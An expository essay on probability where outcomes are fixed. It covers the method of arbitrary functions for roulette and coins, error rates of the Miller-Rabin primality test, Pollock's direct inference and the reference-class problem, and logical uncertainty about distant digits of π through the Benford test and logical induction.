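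He is willing to drop the condition about actual series and keep only the facts that make smoothness robust. A coin that someone tosses once and then melts can then have a probability of heads of 1/2. This also helps explain why the nomic probability of heads for such a coin should be near 1/2. The result depends on the coin's upward speed and rate of spin, and small changes in either can reverse it. If the physically possible tosses vary smoothly in both, about half of them land heads, whatever their exact proportions. The figure is only approximate, and Gallow mentions an analysis by the statistician Persi Diaconis and colleagues that allows for the coin's wobble and gives the side that starts face up a probability of about 0.51.

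Other philosophers take the curve to describe credences. Leonard Savage pointed out that people with very different opinions about the speed will nearly agree about the color, as long as none of them has precise views about the speed. Wayne Myrvold restricted this to credences that would be reasonable for someone who knew how the wheel worked. Gallow objects that a reasonable person might have good evidence that the wheel will land on black, and that such evidence doesn't change the chance. He therefore uses only the credences that would be reasonable before any evidence. He has to assume that, without evidence, it would be unreasonable to strongly favor one thin band of speeds over its neighbors. This assumption is much weaker than requiring people to consider all speeds equally likely, and it seems hard to reject.

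De Canson (2022), in *Objectivity and the Method of Arbitrary Functions*, argues that the method can't settle which of these readings is right. The method is a mathematical theorem, so the probability of red is a frequency if the curve describes frequencies of speeds, and a credence if the curve describes someone's credences. She accepts that the method shows this probability to be robust, in that it hardly changes when the curve does, but she denies that robustness makes a probability objective. The outcomes of a chaotic system are objective even though they are very sensitive to how the system starts.

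De Canson is right that the theorem doesn't determine how to interpret its probabilities. But this matters less for the wheel, where the probability of red is about one half whether we read it as a frequency or a credence. Strevens has the simpler explanation of why casinos see steady rates of red, since the speeds of actual spins, not anyone's credences, cause the results.

### Whether determinism leaves only 0 and 1

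Popper agreed with Lewis that "objective physical probabilities are incompatible with determinism". In Loewer's summary of the argument for this view, which he rejects, the starting state of the universe and the deterministic laws together imply every other fact, so "there is no further fact for a probability statement to be about". On this view, the chance of red on a given spin is 1 if the wheel will stop on red and 0 if it won't, and any other number measures our ignorance.

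A machine that Diaconis and colleagues built makes this view attractive. It tosses a coin so precisely that the coin always lands with the same side up as it started. Nobody would say that heads has a chance of one half when the machine tosses a coin that starts heads up. But a person could happen to toss the coin in exactly the same way, and the only difference would be that onlookers could predict the machine's toss.

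Gallow counters that a casino using a loaded die can't defend itself by saying that nobody knew the die was loaded, because whether a die is fair depends on how its mass is distributed, which is a physical fact. He also suspects that part of the dispute is about the word "chance". Someone who reserves it for fundamental physics can call the wheel's probability of one half "epistemic" and still agree with him about everything else.

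Ismael (2009), in *Probability in Deterministic Physics*, argues more generally that nobody can use a deterministic theory to make predictions without a probability measure over the physically possible trajectories, meaning the histories that the laws allow. Physicists represent each possible state of a system as a point in an abstract space. Under deterministic laws only one trajectory passes through each point, so someone who knew the exact state of the universe would not need probabilities. But people know the state only approximately, which narrows it to a region of the space, and usually infinitely many trajectories lead out of a region. In some of them a comet destroys the laboratory, or all the air collects in one corner of the room. A scientist who ignores these trajectories is relying on their low probability, which doesn't follow from the laws.

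Ismael shows that treating all the possibilities as equally probable can give different answers depending on how the possibilities are measured. In an example she adapts from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 cm. If all lengths are equally probable, half the cubes have sides shorter than 1 cm. If all face areas up to 4 cm² are equally probable, only a quarter do. Which answer is right depends on the cubes the factory actually makes.

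Ismael concludes that any physical theory should include a measure alongside its laws. Laplace imagined an intelligence that could predict everything because it knew all the laws and the exact state of the world. Ismael points out that even this intelligence couldn't work out from the laws how probable red is for a wheel whose speed is between 20 and 30. It doesn't need that probability to make its predictions, because it always knows the exact speed.

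The probabilities in her measure are indefinite, like Pollock's. She calls them "general" and writes PrG(A/B) for the probability that a random pick from the Bs is an A. Pollock identifies such probabilities with proportions of physically possible cases, whereas she treats them as a basic assumption of a theory, which the evidence supports or undermines along with the rest of the theory. *A Modest Proposal About Chance* defines the chance of a single event as its general probability given the whole history of the world up to that time. If that history and the laws determine the result of a spin, the chance of red on that spin is 0 or 1, as Popper thought. The general probability of red for spins at speeds between 20 and 30 is still about one half.

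This seems the best answer to the objection, because it preserves what is right in the objection. But it does not force anyone to regard the measure as a feature of the world. A subjectivist could agree that predictions need a measure and say that each forecaster supplies their own. Ismael replies that a theory's fit with the evidence would then vary from person to person. She is clearly right about the factory, where anyone can measure the cubes, but it is harder to say what would make a measure correct for a kind of system that nobody has sampled.

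### Inputs as starting conditions

The derivation of the bound needs only a rule that assigns an outcome to each starting value and a distribution over those values. It doesn't use any physics. De Canson makes this point with an urn of numbered balls, where the even balls are blue and the odd ones are white, so each number has a color without anything moving. A deterministic computation is also such a rule, with its input as the starting value.

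Suppose one program reports whether a whole number from 0 to 9,999 is even, and another reports whether it is greater than 7,500. If all the inputs are equally likely, the first program outputs yes with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.25. Now suppose that larger numbers are more likely, in proportion to their size. The first probability barely changes, to 0.49995, but the second rises to 0.44. The first program's output changes from each number to the next, so any smooth distribution gives nearly the same probability. The second program's output changes only once, so its probability depends almost entirely on the distribution.

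Even the first program is vulnerable to an input distribution that isn't smooth. If its inputs are shop prices in cents, most may well be odd, because shops often set prices that end in 99.

Gallow's example of a slot machine shows both effects in one computation. The machine starts from a seed, which is a number between 0 and 1. At each pull, it multiplies the current number by a constant *a*, adds another constant *b*, and keeps only the part after the decimal point. It pays out if the result is between 0.222 and 0.223. Gallow suggests setting *a* to about 9,246, so raising the seed by about 0.0001 takes the first result through its whole range. For the second result, an increase of about 0.00000001 is enough. The seeds that pay out on the 300th pull therefore lie in extremely thin bands scattered across the range, and they make up about one seed in a thousand. Almost any smooth distribution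 over seeds gives the 300th pull a payout probability of about 1/1,000.

But suppose the casino's owners picked six seeds at random and rolled a die to choose one of them, and only the third seed leads to a payout on the 300th pull. Someone who knows this should put the probability at 1/6. If 6,000 machines fit this description, about 1,000 of them will pay out on that pull, not 6. The program is the same in both calculations, but six isolated seeds are not a smooth distribution. Using the earliest available starting conditions doesn't solve the problem in general, because the owners picked the six seeds before they rolled the die, and a calculation that starts from that earlier choice gives 1/1,000 again.

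Programs with very fine alternation are common. Programmers design hash functions, for example, so that similar inputs give unrelated outputs. The toy network with weight 0.5 is at the opposite extreme, because its output passes 1 only when the input is 2. With inputs from a standard bell curve, an output greater than 1 has a probability of about 0.02. If the bell curve is twice as wide, the probability is 0.16, and if it is centered on 2 instead of 0, the probability is 0.5. All three curves are smooth, but with only one boundary, the differences between them don't average out.

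An image classifier's error rate can depend on its mix of inputs in the same way. Suppose a network mislabels 1% of daytime photographs and 10% of nighttime ones. Its error rate is 1.9% if a tenth of its photographs were taken at night, and 5.5% if half were.

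## A number that passes a primality test: from a rate in a class to one fixed case

Encryption software often needs prime numbers with hundreds of digits. It usually finds them by picking large odd numbers at random and testing each one until one passes. The most common test, the Miller-Rabin test, never rejects a prime, but it occasionally passes a composite number, which is a product of smaller whole numbers. People therefore call a number that passes "probably prime" and may add a probability such as 0.999999. But the number was either prime or composite before anyone tested it, so the probability has to come from some class of numbers or tests. It isn't obvious how such a probability applies to one number.

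### How the Miller–Rabin test works

One round of the test on an odd number n has the following steps. "Remainder" always means the remainder after dividing by n.

1. Halve n − 1 repeatedly until the result is odd. Call the result u and the number of halvings s, so that n − 1 = 2ˢ · u.
2. Pick a whole number a from 1 to n − 1 at random. This is the base.
3. Find the remainder of aᵘ. If it is 1 or n − 1, the number passes.
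4. Otherwise, square the remainder and take the remainder of the result, up to s − 1 times. If n − 1 ever appears, the number passes.
5. If it never appears, n is composite.

For n = 13, n − 1 = 12 = 2² · 3, so u is 3 and s is 2. With base 2, the remainder of 2³ modulo 13 is 8, which is neither 1 nor 12. Squaring 8 gives 64, which has remainder 12, so 13 passes.

Every prime passes with every base. If n is prime, aⁿ⁻¹ has remainder 1 by Fermat's little theorem, so repeatedly squaring aᵘ eventually gives 1. Because n is prime, only the remainders 1 and n − 1 have squares with remainder 1, so the sequence must either start at 1 or reach n − 1 just before it first reaches 1.

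A composite number passes with some bases and fails with others. For 91 = 7 × 13, n − 1 is 2 · 45, so a base a passes only if a⁴⁵ leaves remainder 1 or 90 when divided by 91. With base 2 the remainder is 57, which shows that 91 is composite. With base 10, 91 passes. Since 10³ is 1 less than 11 × 91, it is equivalent to −1 modulo 91, and so is 10⁴⁵ = (10³)¹⁵, which therefore leaves remainder 90. In all, 18 of the 90 bases let 91 pass, so it passes a round with probability 1/5.

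In 1980 Rabin and Louis Monier independently proved that an odd composite number passes with at most a quarter of its bases. If each round uses a new random base, a composite number therefore passes t rounds with probability at most 4⁻ᵗ. For ten rounds this is just under one in a million. The bound holds for every composite number, no matter who chose it or why, because only the bases are random.

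### From passing the test to being prime

The test's guarantee limits how often composite numbers pass. How often numbers that pass are composite also depends on how common primes are among the numbers tested, so the guarantee doesn't imply that a number that has passed t rounds is prime with probability at least 1 − 4⁻ᵗ. If someone tests only composite numbers, every number that passes is composite. Fitelson's patient, whose positive result was probably a false alarm, was in a similar position.

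Suppose the software draws random odd numbers with 1,024 binary digits, or about 308 decimal ones. Around one number in 710 of this size is prime, or about one odd number in 355. Of 355 million such odd numbers, about 1 million are prime, and all of them pass ten rounds. The other 354 million are composite, and on average at most 354 million / 4¹⁰ ≈ 338 of them pass. Up to 338 of the 1,000,338 numbers that pass may therefore be composite, a share of about 3.4 × 10⁻⁴, which is more than 300 times 4⁻¹⁰. On this reasoning, it takes 15 rounds to bring the share of composites below one in a million.

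### Why random numbers do much better

The calculation assumes that all composite numbers are as bad as the worst ones. Damgård, Landrock and Pomerance (1993), in *Average case error estimates for the strong probable prime test*, replaced this assumption with an average. They considered a program that draws k-bit odd numbers, all equally likely, until one passes t rounds, and they wrote p(k, t) for the probability that this number is composite. For a single round, they proved that

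p(k, 1) < k² · 4^(2 − √k).

For k = 1,024, this is 2²⁰ · 2⁻⁶⁰ = 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. Under the worst-case calculation for one round, up to 99% of the numbers that pass could be composite. After ten rounds, the average-case bound is below 10⁻⁵⁰.

The average is so low because few composite numbers pass with close to a quarter of their bases. A base passes only if it satisfies a condition for each prime factor p of n. The number of remainders on division by p that satisfy this condition is at most the largest common factor of n − 1 and p − 1. For 91, this factor is 6 for both primes, so the condition excludes none of the six nonzero remainders on division by 7 and only half of the twelve on division by 13. For 77 = 7 × 11, the largest common factor is only 2 for both primes, and 77 passes with just two bases, 1 and 76. Large random composites are usually more like 77, and their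 prime factors also tend to be large, so the passing bases make up a tiny share of the total.

*Further investigations with the strong probable prime test* proves that p(k, t) is at most 4⁻ᵗ for every k ≥ 2 and t ≥ 1. So the tempting figure is correct for numbers drawn in this way, but proving it takes a separate theorem about random numbers, and that theorem doesn't cover numbers from other sources.

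Einsele and Paterson (2023), in *Average Case Error Estimates of the Strong Lucas Test*, make the same distinction for a different primality test. They derive average-case bounds for random numbers, but point out that an adversary could choose a composite that is likely to pass, which calls for a worst-case bound. For Miller–Rabin, an adversary could choose a number of the form p(2p − 1), such as 91, where p = 7. If p and 2p − 1 are both prime and p leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, the share of passing bases approaches one quarter as p grows. It is already 23% for 703 = 19 × 37.

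Suppose a criminal sends a bank a 1,024-bit number of this form, and it passes ten rounds by luck. The bank can't use the bound of 10⁻⁵⁰, although it could have if its own computer had drawn the same number at random.

### Nomic probabilities of numbers

Pollock's axioms let us say what kind of probability these rates are. He doesn't work out his theory for arithmetic in general, so the following argument applies his axioms but isn't his own. He does calculate one small example by counting. If x and y are whole numbers no greater than 2, and x is less than y, then (x, y) is (0, 1), (0, 2) or (1, 2), and Pollock gives x = 1 a nomic probability of 1/3.

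Let C be the set of odd 1,024-bit numbers, A the set of primes in C, and W the set of physically possible worlds. Pollock's physically possible members of C are pairs (w, n) of a world and a number. Whether a number is odd or prime doesn't vary between worlds. If the same numbers exist in all of them, the pairs are simply W × C, and those with a prime number are W × A. By the crossproduct principle,

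ρ(W × A, W × C) = ρ(W, W) · ρ(A, C) = ρ(A, C).

Since C is finite, ρ(A, C) is the proportion of its members that are prime, about 1/355. The possible worlds make no difference to this ratio, so for mathematical objects nomic probability reduces to counting. This also avoids the problem of how to measure an infinite set of possible cases, at least for finite classes of numbers.

When C contains only one number, ρ(A, C) is 1 if that number is prime and 0 if it is composite. As with the toy network, any possible output of a program with a fixed input also has a nomic probability of 1 or 0 if the reference property covers only correct runs. If it also covers runs with hardware faults, the right output has a nomic probability slightly below 1.

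### Direct inference and the choice of class

Someone considering a single number wants a definite probability for it, and direct inference is supposed to provide one. Hans Reichenbach, who pioneered the theory, recommended using the narrowest class that contains the case and has a reliably known rate. Pollock uses the class's defining property, which he calls the reference property.

For example, 25 of the whole numbers from 1 to 100 are prime, but six of the ten that end in 7 are. If a friend picks one of the 100 numbers and tells you only that it ends in 7, Reichenbach's rule gives a probability of 0.6 that it is prime, not 0.25.

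The reference-class problem is that every case belongs to many classes with different rates, and there isn't always a narrowest one with a known rate. Suppose we know two facts about a random odd 1,024-bit number. It ends in 7, which rules out divisibility by 5 and raises the rate of primes from 1/355 to about 1/284. Its digits don't add up to a multiple of 3, which rules out divisibility by 3 and on its own would raise the rate to about 1/237. Neither class contains the other. If we don't know the rate for numbers with both properties, Reichenbach would suspend judgment. Kyburg would say the probability lies between the two rates, but this seems wrong, because each fact makes it more likely that the number is prime, so the two together should raise the probability above either rate.

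Pollock proposes a formula for such cases. If the rate is a in a wide class, and r and s in two narrower classes within it, we should expect the rate among things that belong to both narrower classes to be

Y(r, s : a) = rs(1 − a) / (a(1 − r − s) + rs).

For example, if 10% of people have a disease, and a positive result on either of two tests raises the probability to 40%, the formula gives 80% for someone who tests positive on both. The formula is exact if the tests are independent both among sick people and among healthy people. Pollock argues that it is reasonable to assume this unless we have evidence against it. For the two facts about our number, the formula gives about 1/189. We can check this directly, because excluding multiples of 3 and 5 leaves 8/15 of the odd numbers, and 355 × 8/15 is about 189.

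### Whether determinism defeats the inference

Suppose a computer has drawn an odd 1,024-bit number n that nobody has tested. Direct inference gives n a probability of 1/355 of being prime. But n also belongs to the class that contains only n, which is the narrowest possible. We don't know whether the rate of primes in this class is 0 or 1, but we know it isn't 1/355. If this defeats the inference, direct inference can never give a mathematical statement a probability between 0 and 1.

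In *Two Problems of Direct Inference*, the philosopher Paul Thorn credits Kyburg with first describing a more general form of this problem. The frequency of any feature in a one-member class is 0 or 1, so always preferring the narrowest class would defeat every interesting direct inference, including those about dogs. Kyburg's solution was to state all frequencies as intervals. If we know only that the frequency in the one-member class is from 0 to 1, this doesn't conflict with a rate of 1/355 in the wider class.

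In Pollock's theory, the nomic probability that a particular dachshund, Flint, lives to 12 is a proportion of possible cases. Flint may live to 12 in some physically possible worlds and not in others, so, as Thorn notes, Pollock's probabilities for one-member classes can lie between 0 and 1. The same reasoning doesn't give n an intermediate probability of being prime, because n is prime either in every world or in none.

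The exact wording of Pollock's rules for defeat therefore matters. The statistical syllogism, his rule for forming beliefs, gives a reason to believe that c is F when c is G and prob(F/G) is high. Pollock then asks when knowing that c also has a property H undercuts this reason. His 2009 paper has a separate rule for direct inference.

| Rule | Required probability of F given the extra information | Required projectibility | Is knowing "0 or 1" enough? |
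|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical syllogism, 1990 | Lower than prob(F/G) | F with respect to H | No |
| Statistical syllogism, 2007 | Lower than prob(F/G) | H | No |
| Statistical syllogism, 2009 | Lower than prob(F/G) | H with respect to G | No |
| Direct inference, 2009 | Different from prob(F/G) | None stated | Yes |

The statistical syllogism still applies in all three versions. Among odd 1,024-bit numbers, 354 in 355 are composite, which is a strong reason to believe that n is composite, provided that "composite" is projectible. To undercut this reason, we would have to know that the probability of being composite is lower than 354/355 for n itself. We know only that that probability is 0 or 1, and it may well be 1.

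The rule for direct inference is different. An inference to a probability of r is undercut if we know that the case has a property V more specific than the reference property, and that the probability given V is not r. Let V be the property of being n. We know that n has V, that V is more specific than being an odd 1,024-bit number, and that the probability of being prime given V isn't 1/355. Read literally, the rule undercuts the inference to 1/355, and it does the same to direct inferences about any fixed mathematical fact.

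Projectibility might block this, although the 2009 rule doesn't mention it. Thorn reads Pollock's earlier theory as limiting direct inference to projectible properties. Such a limit is clearly useful for some classes, such as the one that contains n and all the odd 1,024-bit composites. This class is narrower than the class of all odd 1,024-bit numbers, and its rate of primes is practically zero. But that is no reason to think that n is composite, because we could build the same sort of class around a number we knew to be prime. The class's defining property is "being n or composite", and Pollock holds that joining two projectible properties with "or" doesn't always produce a projectible one.

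"Being n" is not a combination of this kind, but it seems to fail the 2009 requirement for the statistical syllogism, because nobody could learn from a sample of several odd numbers that odd numbers tend to be n. Without an analysis of projectibility, however, this is only a judgment about one case. Thorn criticizes Kyburg and Pollock for using projectibility ad hoc to deal with counterexamples, and the same criticism would apply here.

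Pollock's derivation of the rule gives a better answer. By the theorem behind it, if we know the probability for the narrower class, we should use that value instead of r. If we know only that the value is 0 or 1, the theorem gives us nothing to replace 1/355. In discussing independence, Pollock also denies that defeaters can come from a recipe that works automatically for any inference, and he says that this holds for all his principles. "Being n" comes from such a recipe, because every object c has the property of being c.

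Every odd 1,024-bit number has its own probability of being prime, which is either 0 or 1, so learning this about n doesn't distinguish it from the others. Restricting the class to numbers with this property leaves the class unchanged, with a rate of 1/355. So knowing that the answer is already settled should not defeat the inference. The "different from" wording is too broad, and the rule should require information that sets the case apart.

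Thorn gives a precise test for such information, which compares what we know about the narrower class with what we would know about an arbitrary subset of the same size. For an arbitrary one-member subset of the odd 1,024-bit numbers, we would also know only that the rate is 0 or 1, and we would give a rate of 1 the same probability, so what we know about the narrower class is not a defeater.

The test also shows that information about the narrower class can defeat the inference even if it doesn't give an exact rate. In Thorn's example, 51% of the balls in a company's urns are red, and a certain ball comes from an urn with 100 balls. An inspector then learns that 49 of the 100 are white. The share of red balls in this urn can't be above 51% and may be lower, so 0.51 is no longer a reasonable probability that the ball is red. Kyburg's and Pollock's rules still allow that value, but Thorn's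 test doesn't, because an arbitrary set of 100 balls could be more than 51% red.

Theories that treat probabilities as credences have similar problems. *Admissibility and Bayesian direct inference (2020)* discusses unintuitive defeaters that arise in these theories even for mundane direct inferences and argues that ordinary probability spaces are full of them.

### What the inference can establish

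Even if nothing undercuts the inference, its conclusion is false under Pollock's own definition of definite probability. He defines the definite probability of a statement as the proportion of worlds in which it is true, counting only the physically possible worlds that fit everything a person is warranted in believing. But "n is prime" is true in all of these worlds or in none, however little the person knows, so its definite probability is 0 or 1, not 1/355. Anyone who notices this has a rebutting defeater, a reason to reject the conclusion itself.

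It is still reasonable to use 1/355 for n, but as a credence. Thorn's *On the Preference for More Specific Reference Classes* defends direct inference on these terms with an argument about accuracy. Thorn considers people who know the rate in each of the narrowest classes they can distinguish, and who give the same credence to every case within such a class. He proves that they can do no better than to use the class's rate as that credence. This holds for every proper measure of accuracy, meaning one by which people never expect to score better by misreporting their credences. He ignores one-member classes when nothing substantive is known about them.

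The ten numbers up to 100 that end in 7 illustrate the result. A common proper measure squares the difference between each credence and the truth, counting truth as 1 and falsehood as 0. A person who gives each of the ten numbers a credence of 0.6 of being prime has an average squared error of 0.24. With a credence of 0.25 for each, the rate for all numbers up to 100, the average is about 0.36, and with a credence of 1 it is 0.4. Someone who knew which six were prime would have no error, because they could give those six a credence of 1 and the other four a credence of 0.

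This justification depends on a known rate for the class, not on n having an intermediate probability of its own. The bank doesn't know that rate for numbers that strangers send it.

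## A distant digit of π: degrees of belief about what is already settled

The digit in the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal place of π is either a 7 or it isn't, and probably no one will ever find out which. People have computed π to more than 10¹⁴ places, but the usual methods would need more than 10¹⁰⁰ steps to get that far. Most people would still put the probability of a 7 at 10%.

The credence of 1/355 that an untested number is prime relied on a known rate of primes in the class it came from. For π, the rate comes only from a sample, the first million decimal places, of which 99,800 (about 10%) are 7s. The 10¹⁰⁰th place lies far outside that sample, and nobody drew it at random. Whether it is a 7 is a fixed mathematical fact, so its nomic probability of being a 7 is 0 or 1, and 10% can only be a credence. What could make 10% a better credence than 2% or 97%, when anyone who knew the digit would use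 none of them?

### Logical omniscience

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from facts a person already has, because they lack the time or computing power to work it out. Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), illustrate it with a box. A ball goes in through one chute, sets off an elaborate chain of mechanisms, and comes out through one of two others. Someone who has never seen inside the box is uncertain about the world, while someone who has the complete plans but cannot trace the ball's path to the end is logically uncertain. MIRI's *New report*, which announced their paper, gives a software example in which someone knows a program and its programming language but not the program's output.

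In principle, thinking is enough to remove logical uncertainty. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) contrasts uncertainty about whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, which arithmetic alone can resolve, with uncertainty about an unseen coin toss, which no amount of thought can resolve.

The usual axioms rule out this kind of uncertainty because they describe a logically omniscient reasoner. They make B at least as probable as A whenever A implies B, and in standard logic every statement implies every mathematical truth. A person who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must therefore also be certain of the distant digit's true value, so a 10% credence that the digit is a 7 violates the axioms whether or not it is a 7.

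The betting argument for the axioms has the same problem. If the digit is a 3, an opponent who knows this can sell a ticket on 7 for 10 cents to anyone whose credence is 10%, with no risk of paying out. Ellery Eells considered this standard implausibly strong, because the opponent needs to know only one logical fact that the buyer doesn't.

### Early responses

The statistician I. J. Good recognized the problem by 1950 and proposed weaker rules of consistency for people with limited time. He later used the term "dynamic probability" for a probability that can change through thought alone. For example, a chess player may give White a 60% chance of winning, then notice that White can force checkmate and raise the probability to nearly 100%, although no piece has moved.

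The computer scientist Boaz Barak points out in *Bayesianism, frequentism, and the planted clique*, however, that stopping an arbitrary program early usually yields nothing useful, although some algorithms, such as gradient descent, are exceptions. He wants a theory of what observers with limited computing power can infer.

Leonard Savage pointed out in 1967 that the theory of credences, taken literally, requires a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π to compute the digit, even if this costs more than they could win. He wanted a theory that takes the effort of thinking into account. A few seconds on a laptop may be worthwhile for a $1 bet on the 87,653rd digit, but no prize would justify a computation of 10¹⁰⁰ steps.

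In the same year, the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed replacing what is logically possible with what is possible as far as the person knows. Then a person's credence in B may be lower than their credence in A until they work out that A implies B. This permits a credence of 10% that the digit is 7, but it also permits a credence of 97%. Garrabrant and colleagues object that the approach doesn't explain how to choose a credence before anyone has found the implication.

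Haim Gaifman, a logician and philosopher, first studied reasoners with unlimited time. In 1964 he proposed that a reasoner's credence in a general claim, such as the claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, should approach certainty as the examples the reasoner has checked come to include every case. No computable method can satisfy this condition and also make all its credences consistent in the long run. In 2004 Gaifman turned to reasoners with limited resources. He applied the axioms of probability only to a limited set of statements and to the logical connections a person can work out among them.

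### Pollock's case against subjective probability

Pollock argues that subjective probabilities, meaning degrees of belief that obey the probability axioms, make sense only for ideal agents. Real people also have degrees of belief, but these need not obey the axioms.

Pollock thinks nothing could guarantee that degrees of belief obey the probability axioms, which require probability 1 for every necessary truth. Alonzo Church proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every sentence of first-order logic (the standard logic of "and", "not", "every" and "some"), whether the sentence is a logical truth. So neither a person nor a computer has a procedure that ensures every necessary truth gets probability 1.

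Subjectivists generally retreat to saying that only ideal agents, with unlimited memory and speed, obey the axioms. They then define a real person's subjective probability as the degree of belief that person would have if ideally rational. Pollock replies that there may be no such number. Subjectivists typically count any degrees of belief that obey the axioms as rational, and they offer no rules for repairing those that don't. A person with inconsistent beliefs could therefore become rational by adopting almost any degree of belief in a given statement, as long as the rest were adjusted to fit.

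Under the definition, everyone's subjective probability that the digit of π is a 7 would be 0 or 1, because an ideally rational person would know the digit. That number is wrong, and it is no use to someone deciding whether to buy a ticket for 10 cents.

A defender of subjective probability could start by pointing out that Church's theorem only rules out a method that works for every sentence. A simple program can settle any digit of π if it runs for long enough, so the only difficulty with the digit is the amount of computation required. And a person who considers only ten statements, one for each possible value of the digit, can easily make the ten credences add up to 1. This is close to Gaifman's later approach.

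The defender could also treat the axioms as a standard that nobody fully meets. People can't avoid every mistake in arithmetic, but they still have a reason to correct the ones they find. Likewise, a person who notices that their ten credences add up to 1.2 has a reason to change them. This seems right, but it doesn't answer Pollock's complaint about the missing rules for repair. A more ambitious reply is to replace the axioms with a standard that a computable reasoner can meet, and then prove that reasonable credences follow from it.

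### The Benford test

Any such reasoner should at least handle cases where the right credence seems obvious. Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015) proposed a test of this in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*. The test uses the numbers 3↑ⁿ3, where n is the number of arrows. With one arrow, the number is 3³ = 27. With two, it is 3²⁷ = 7,625,597,484,987. With three, it is 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, with 7,625,597,484,987 threes in all.

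The nth sentence in the test is "The first digit of 3↑ⁿ3 is a 1". It is false for n = 1, where the number is 27, and for n = 2, where the number starts with a 7. Garrabrant and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone will ever know whether it is true for n = 3.

All these numbers are powers of 3, whose first digits follow Benford's law, which means that the digit d comes first with frequency log₁₀(1 + 1/d). For a 1, this is log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.301. Six of the first twenty powers of 3 start with a 1. The first digit of 3ᵏ depends only on the part of k × log₁₀ 3 after the decimal point, and it is a 1 when that part is less than log₁₀ 2. As k increases, these parts spread evenly between 0 and 1, much as a wheel's stopping points spread over its pockets.

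An algorithm passes the Benford test if its probability for the nth sentence approaches log₁₀ 2 as n grows. It must answer in far less time than computing the digits would take. A programmer could cheat by writing 0.301 into the program, so the 2015 paper also defines a general version of the test. This version covers any sequence of sentences that fast programs can't distinguish from tosses of a coin that comes up "true" with probability p. If a short, fast program selects some of the sentences, the share of true ones among the first m selected must stay close to p. The permitted gap shrinks roughly as 1/√m and is wider for longer programs. A sequence of real tosses of such a coin would satisfy this condition with probability 1.

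The paper's algorithm searches for a probability P for sentence number N as follows:

1. It lists all short programs that accept N within the time limit. Any two of these programs, X and Y, define a class, which consists of all the sentences that both accept.
2. It tries to prove or disprove the members of each class in order, and it calculates the share F that is provable among those it settles before the first failure.
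3. It gives P a penalty for the gap between F and P. The penalty is larger if the class has many settled members and smaller if Y is a long program. A long X adds a penalty of its own.
4. For each Y, it uses the X that makes the penalty smallest. It then returns the P whose largest remaining penalty is the lowest.

This is a mechanical way of choosing a reference class. X defines a class for the sentence, and Y is used to search for a narrower one with a different rate. In the example of the ten numbers ending in 7, the class of all numbers up to 100 would be a poor choice of X for any of them, because a very short program Y can pick out numbers that end in 7.

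Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the algorithm passes the general test. To conclude that it also passes the original test, they have to assume, plausibly but without proof, that no fast program can distinguish the sentences about 3↑ⁿ3 from coin tosses. They leave open whether any algorithm can both pass the general test and assign probabilities that obey the axioms in the long run.

### Logical induction

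*Logical Induction*, from the following year, replaces the list of classes with a market. It keeps the idea behind the betting argument but limits the computing power of the opponents. The set-up has five parts:

1. Every sentence has a ticket that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. An algorithm sets the prices each day, and these prices are its credences.
2. A separate program slowly proves theorems, one after another, and so gradually settles which tickets pay.
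3. A trader is a program that buys and sells tickets each day at the market's prices. It is efficient if the number of steps it takes on day n is no more than some fixed power of n, such as n³, times a constant.
4. A trader exploits the market if its losses can never exceed some fixed amount but its possible gains grow without limit.
5. The prices meet the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits the market.

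Suppose the market keeps pricing tickets on 7 at 15 cents for one distant digit after another, although only a tenth of those digits are 7s. A trader starts with $1 and spends a tenth of its money each time on tickets against 7, which cost 85 cents each and pay $1 if the digit is not a 7. It waits for these tickets to settle before buying more. If 100 of the first 1,000 digits are 7s, its $1 grows to about $180. The trader can never lose more than its original dollar, and its winnings grow without limit, so it exploits the market.

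Traders can also profit from inconsistent prices. If tickets for "this program outputs 0" and "this program outputs 1" each cost 60 cents, a trader can sell one of each for $1.20 and pay out at most $1, without computing the program's output. The criterion therefore forces credences to become roughly consistent before anyone knows the answers.

Garrabrant and colleagues describe an algorithm and prove that it meets the criterion. A trader's orders have to change gradually with the prices, so for any given trader one can find prices at which it makes no trades. For example, a trader that buys tickets on 7 below 10 cents and sells them above 10 cents does nothing at exactly 10 cents. The algorithm combines the traders into a single one, which includes more of them each day, and then sets prices that this combined trader can't exploit.

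One theorem in the paper is about sequences such as distant digits. It covers any sequence of sentences that a program can write out efficiently and that the theorem prover eventually proves or disproves. Suppose that a share p of the sentences are true, and that no efficient way of selecting infinitely many of them, even one based on the market's past prices, gives a different share in the long run. Then the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches p.

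This theorem gives 10% only if the digits are far enough out. The number of steps needed to compute the nth digit of π grows only a little faster than n, so an efficient trader can compute that digit on day n and trade on the answer. Suppose instead that the nth sentence is about the 10ⁿth digit, so that the sentence for day 100 is "the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π is a 7". If these digits look random to every efficient trader, the prices approach 10 cents. The paper's own example about π also depends on late digits being difficult to predict.

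### What the 10% means

On this account, the 10% belongs to a series of prices, and it means that no efficiently computable trader can make unlimited profits from them while risking only a limited amount. Whether this is true depends on the digits of π and on how much computing counts as efficient, not on anyone's attitude toward the digit 7. The criterion covers every efficiently computable trader, including those no one has thought of. If there is a quick way to compute the 10ⁿth digit, prices that stay at 10 cents therefore fail the criterion, even if no one ever discovers the method.

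The account partly answers Pollock, because a computer can meet the criterion without being an ideal agent. But two algorithms can both meet it and assign different credences to the same sentence on the same day, so there is still no single credence that a limited reasoner should have.

The guarantees also hold only in the long run. The theorem gives no useful limit on how many days the price of a 7 takes to settle near 10 cents, and day 100 may be much too early. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", since it wastes computing power and cannot choose which questions to work on.

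The criterion guarantees nothing about the price of a single sentence on a single day. Suppose someone takes a market that meets the criterion and changes one price, so that on day 100 a ticket on the 10¹⁰⁰th digit being a 7 costs 97 cents. The changed market still meets the criterion, because each trader can gain only a limited amount from this one mistake. The paper remarks that a reasoner who was almost sure, for no reason, that this digit is a 9 would arouse suspicion. The suspicion is surely right, but the criterion only rules out making such mistakes forever.

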